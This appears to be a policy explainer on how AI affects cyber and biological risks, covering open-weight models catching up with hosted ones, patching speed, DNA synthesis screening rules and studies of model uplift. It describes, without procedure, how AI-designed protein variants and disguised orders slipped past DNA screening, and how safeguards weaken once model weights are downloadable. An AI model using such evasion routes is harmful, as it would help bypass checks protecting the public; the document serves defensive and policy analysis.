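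Open models are taking less time to match hosted ones. The UK AI Security Institute compared GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, with earlier hosted models. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on a simulated company network, which put it four to seven months behind. The newest model in the Zero Energy test came out in November 2026. If the same gap applies, an open model would match it between March and June 2027. The NCSC expects open models to have comparable skills sometime in 2027.

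The date is uncertain. The institute warned that it was not predicting from its comparison whether open models would repeat the large jump hosted models made in April 2026. The Decoder reports that a later open-weight model, Kimi K3, was still far behind the leading American systems on cyber tasks.

Open models can also be much cheaper to use. The institute estimated that a run on one of its ranges, using 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could use it to try about 70 networks for the cost of one attempt with Opus.

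Whether a few months are enough depends on what the defender has to repair. Rescorla cites Mozilla's report that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Mozilla had early access to the model and can send a repaired browser to its users over the internet. A water company may have to shut down a pumping station and send an engineer to update its control computer. Some old equipment will never get a patch because its maker no longer supports it.

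The NCSC therefore wants organisations to disconnect anything that doesn't need the internet, replace or remove exposed systems they can't patch, and patch the rest within hours instead of days. A published patch also puts organisations that are slow to install it in more danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw.

Company safeguards will lose some of their value even if the best hosted models stay ahead, because attackers don't need the best model for many targets. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that safeguards won't hold in the long term as smaller open models become able to run on people's own computers. It adds that people who spend years learning a dangerous skill usually acquire a moral code as they learn, and that a model can give someone the ability without years of learning.

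### Can defenders keep up?

Defenders have some advantages. A software maker has its own source code and can run a model on it before release. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that big technology providers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project behind Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. As of early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in attacks three weeks later, but those attacks used familiar weaknesses rather than large numbers of newly found ones.

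Some people at Mozilla expect this work to favour defenders in the end, because a program has a finite number of flaws. Models might also help engineers rewrite old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of mistake. Rescorla mentions that the developers of Bun, a tool for running web software, used Anthropic's Fable model to move it to such a language in under two weeks. But there are fewer examples for the older languages in which much critical software is written, and engineers can't easily review so much new code.

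Rescorla doubts that repairs will come fast enough in the short term. Attackers have similar tools and will probably find many of the same flaws before organisations install the patches. There is already some sign of this, because software maintainers say that several researchers using language models have reported the same flaw to them. David Chismon of the NCSC also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

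NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) points out that defenders can do a lot with AI but can't use it in the same way attackers can. One likely reason is that defenders have more to lose from a mistake. A hospital whose agent wrongly disconnects a ward's computers has harmed its own patients, while an attacker whose agent crashes a server has lost one target among many. So the hospital has to keep a person involved, and that person can't work as fast as the attack. De Gregorio adds that AI detection tools may produce enough false alarms to overwhelm the people who respond to them, as happened without any AI at one of CISA's two organisations.

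The hopeful view seems right for large software makers and organisations with well-staffed security teams, but it is much less convincing for a small hospital or a local water company. Rescorla notes that many critical systems, and many of the free programs that other software depends on, lack money and staff, and wants governments to help pay for their security.

A small organisation can also hand some of its security work to a cloud company. One that runs email, logins and file storage for thousands of small firms can install a patch for all of them at once, and can notice when the same intruder tries one customer after another. It then serves as the kind of intermediary that most intrusions lack. But an attacker who breaks into the cloud company may reach all its customers, and the water company still has to secure the computers that run its pumps.

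## Biological weapons and the screening of DNA orders

Somebody who asks a model for help with a biological weapon leaves no trace with the victims before the attack, whereas a water company with good records can discover a break-in from the traces on its computers. If the model runs on that person's own machine, there is typically no way to know about such use, according to *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people who work in policy.

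Email providers, platforms and payment networks see little evidence that someone is using a model to help make a biological weapon. Only the user sees the model's advice, so no email provider can filter it and no platform can take it down. Any purchases look ordinary, because universities, hospitals and drug companies buy laboratory supplies every day. A bank sees the seller and the amount, but usually not what the customer bought.

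Banks also have far too few attempts to make biological weapons to learn from, whereas fraud gives them millions of examples a year. This rarity would also make nearly all of a detector's alarms false. If, to take invented figures, one in ten million payments to laboratory suppliers came from somebody planning an attack, a detector that wrongly flagged only one honest payment in 10,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each payment from an attacker.

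The provider of a hosted model is better placed to spot a would-be attacker because it can read months of questions from one account. It might still struggle to tell an attacker from a student if, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, most of the questions would be about general biology.

### What a DNA company checks

The nearest equivalent to a spam filter is order screening at the companies that make DNA. Biologists design DNA and RNA sequences on a computer and, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, order them like any other lab supply. They use the material to develop products such as vaccines and diagnostic tests. In 2002 scientists in New York used synthetic DNA to make a working poliovirus, partly to warn that terrorists might one day do something similar.

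*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key place to intercept misuse, because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical genetic material. Unlike a bank, a DNA company knows exactly what the customer is buying and can inspect the order itself, much as an email scanner can inspect an attachment.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how companies came to screen DNA orders. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a short piece of smallpox virus DNA delivered to a house in London, after taking scientific advice on how to make it as harmless as possible. The story showed that many companies did not always screen their orders. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common screening procedure.

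Software first compares each order with databases of regulated pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist decides whether to accept the order, ask the customer for more information or refuse. The company also checks the customer's name against government lists. Members supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research, and keep their screening records for at least eight years. An American company that can't resolve its doubts about an order can contact the FBI.

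False alarms are expensive because a specialist has to look at each one. The price of DNA has fallen much faster than the cost of specialists, so screening now makes up a larger share of the cost of an order. Free software helps with part of that cost. One system, SecureDNA, compares orders with its database while both are encrypted, which protects customers' trade secrets and prevents anyone from using the database as a list of dangerous sequences. *Closing the implementation gap* describes another free program from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation that also offers companies help with checking customers. A small firm can screen orders without writing its own software, but it still needs someone who can judge the results.

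Some DNA never goes through these checks. Not every company screens, and the rules generally exempt very short sequences, which are more likely to set off false alarms. A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that prints DNA on site, doesn't need to order DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that synthetic DNA is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen.

### Two tests of the screening

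Software that screens DNA orders for known sequences may miss new versions of a known protein, just as a spam filter that looks for familiar text may miss reworded spam. Protein design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, can propose such versions. Microsoft researchers noticed the problem in 2023 while preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the confidential two-year project that followed.

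Working only on computers, the team generated altered versions of proteins of concern and tested whether screening software would flag them. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a summary of the paper published in Science that October, says that thousands got through. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), the team alerted the IGSC and federal biosecurity experts, then helped write patches before making the weakness public, an approach borrowed from computer security. Epstein and colleagues report that the patched software flagged 97 per cent of the malicious orders in a second test.

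Nobody made the altered proteins, so the study doesn't show that they would have been harmful. The 3 per cent figure applies to one team's test sequences and to software with the patch installed, and doesn't measure the share of real dangerous orders that companies now miss. Newer design tools may produce sequences that the patch doesn't recognise, so Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) argues that biosecurity tools need continual updates, as other software does. The study is good evidence that companies can repair screening quickly when researchers find a flaw before an attacker does.

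NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a trial system from Google DeepMind that puts a hidden mark in a protein's design without impairing how the protein works. A DNA company could check orders for the mark to help it recognise AI-designed proteins. This would help only with designs from tools that add the mark, and someone who controls an open tool may be able to leave it out.

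In the other test, Edison, Toner and Esvelt sent 38 companies disguised orders for DNA related to a regulated virus. They reported in May 2024 that 36 of the companies had been willing to fill the orders. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the IGSC. The consortium called the study misleading because the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It said its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly.

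That reply has some merit, since companies are supposed to consider a customer's affiliation, and so the test can't show how often the same companies would have supplied a stranger. But if nearly every disguised order from a respected institution passes, the screening is relying heavily on the customer's affiliation. The result suggests more reason to worry about the sequence check than about customer checks.

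Kane and Parker (2024), in *Screening State of Play*, give a less dramatic picture, based on interviews with 18 companies. The companies said they treated every order as potentially dangerous until their checks showed otherwise. But their methods and the sensitivity of their software varied, which Kane and Parker attributed to the lack of standardised oversight.

### Screening rules in the US, the EU and Britain

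Governments have left most of this to the industry until recently.

| | Status | Who has to comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued on 5 November 2026, fully in force in October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, who must buy from approved suppliers | Loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion from it |
| European Union | Law proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Fines of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue |
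| Britain | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody, as the guidance is voluntary | None |

The American policy replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers vouched for their own compliance. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify the organisations that do the screening. Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, to one of these screeners. They must also verify their customers and report flagged orders.

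NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the system as workable. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, particularly welcomes the plan for NIST to test screeners and suppliers with realistic trial orders. Those tests should eventually provide something like a catch rate for the whole approved market. The policy also covers benchtop machines, which will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked.

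The main gap, named in NTI's title, is that private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and the people most likely to misuse DNA may not be doing funded research at all. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market. Major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation of this kind, partly because they now compete with firms that don't pay for screening.

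The policy also leaves out machines that laboratories already own. It encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins, Gronvall notes in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reactions gathered by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts whether NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt, who worked on the test of 38 companies, thinks the policy will make misuse harder and hopes it will lead companies to screen everyone.

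That hope is reasonable, because a company may find it simpler to use one procedure for all its customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. They think rules for the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. China has no national policy on screening, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the IGSC and say they screen orders.

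The EU proposal would go further than current American policy by covering every seller, whoever the customer is, and national governments would carry out audits. Britain's screening guidance is voluntary. Its scope is similar to that of earlier American guidance and includes makers of benchtop machines. It asks suppliers to update their information about customers every 18 months.

### Do models help people make weapons?

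People disagree about how much depends on these checks. If the hardest steps are physical, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a model that explains biology well may add little to the danger, and losing the ability to monitor its users may matter little too. Biologists have long made a related point about tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire in the lab and can't easily write down.

Models already do very well on written tests of virology. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the non-profit SecureBio, higher than the human specialists who had taken it. Such a test measures what a model knows, but not whether a beginner can put its advice into practice.

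Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models, registered their plan in advance and had independent judges assess the results. They describe it as the largest public trial of its kind. The models seemed to help with particular tasks, but the novices who had them were not significantly more likely to complete the core set.

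This is the best public evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because it measured hands-on work. It makes a very large effect on novices unlikely, at least for the models of mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. In a hypothetical case where 10 per cent of novices would succeed without a model and 20 per cent with one, a trial with about 76 people in each group would detect that doubling less than half the time.

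The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have some laboratory training. They may have the manual skills that novices lack and need help only with a particular problem, and a model could be better at giving that kind of help. On general measures, the best open-weight models of December 2026 are also well ahead of anything the novices could have used, so an attacker working in private today would have better help than they did.

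Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with existing weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one.

Anthropic can test its models without their safeguards and consult specialists about the results, so its judgement deserves weight. But as a precaution, a company can reasonably treat a model as having reached a threshold when it can't rule the danger out. That decision doesn't show how many more people could succeed with the model's help. Outsiders also can't easily check the decision, since publishing the most informative tests could be dangerous.

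The trial and the threshold are therefore compatible. Hong and colleagues measured what beginners achieved with the models of mid-2025, while Anthropic assessed a model released more than a year later and had to allow for more capable users. The extra risk was probably small for novices in 2025, and nobody seems to have shown publicly how large it is for a trained person in late 2026.

The uncertainty matters more for an open-weight model because its developer can't add protection after release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic about the higher threshold but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

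Thresholds also bind only the companies that adopt them. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of the release of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open models without presenting evaluations comparable to OpenAI's. If open models trail hosted ones in biology by no more than the three to eight months estimated for other skills, an open model would match Claude Opus 5.5 in biology by about May 2027, before the American screening policy comes fully into force that October.

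### Can physical checks stand alone?

The case for relying on physical checks is that they don't depend on controlling models. A DNA company can screen an order in the same way whether the customer got advice from a local model, a hosted one or a textbook. Making a weapon also takes time, so a refused or reported order may give the police a chance to act before anyone is hurt. Governments can improve these checks without deciding who may download a model, which matters to people who worry about a few companies controlling AI.

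Sentinel Bio, which works to prevent pandemics, compared synthesis screening with more than 200 other physical points of control and decided to put more effort into screening. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030: more than 80 per cent of companies that supply DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers, 90 per cent of providers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and honest customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily.

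These goals are ambitious for an industry in which 36 of 38 companies were willing to fill the test orders. But if exactly 80 per cent of companies screened and 90 per cent of those passed the tests, 28 per cent of all companies would still either not screen or fail. An average across companies may also overstate the protection, because customers choose their supplier. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers are weak.

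Some people think physical checks are too incomplete to stand alone, both because of gaps like these and because a single miss could do so much harm. A spam filter that missed 3 per cent of malicious messages would still be useful, but one successful biological attack could kill a great many people. Defences that stop nine attempts in ten would probably let through at least one of ten independent attempts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the US oversight system as structurally incapable of detecting certain classes of threat.

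This reply seems right about the present. A provider's monitoring and a DNA company's screening also use different evidence. The provider may learn what somebody intends long before they order anything, while the DNA company may see only one order with a plausible explanation. The two checks would therefore tend to miss different people, so losing either would let more attempts through.

But monitoring hosted models doesn't restore that protection once an equally capable model can be downloaded. The decision to release a model's weights therefore matters more for biology than for spam. Özcan and colleagues propose stricter release conditions for more capable models, along with more rigorous DNA screening. They suggest that developers might eventually share some weights only with verified users for approved purposes.

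Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has shown promise for biology, and it is the safeguard that remains most effective after a model is downloaded. *The Open-Weight Problem* reports that filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters did little better than chance on tests of dangerous biological knowledge. They still scored well below unfiltered models after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant documents, and the filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. However, the models were small, and they could still use dangerous information that someone gave them.

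Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary, but only one measure among many. She would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which can save lives after every earlier check has failed and are needed for natural outbreaks anyway.
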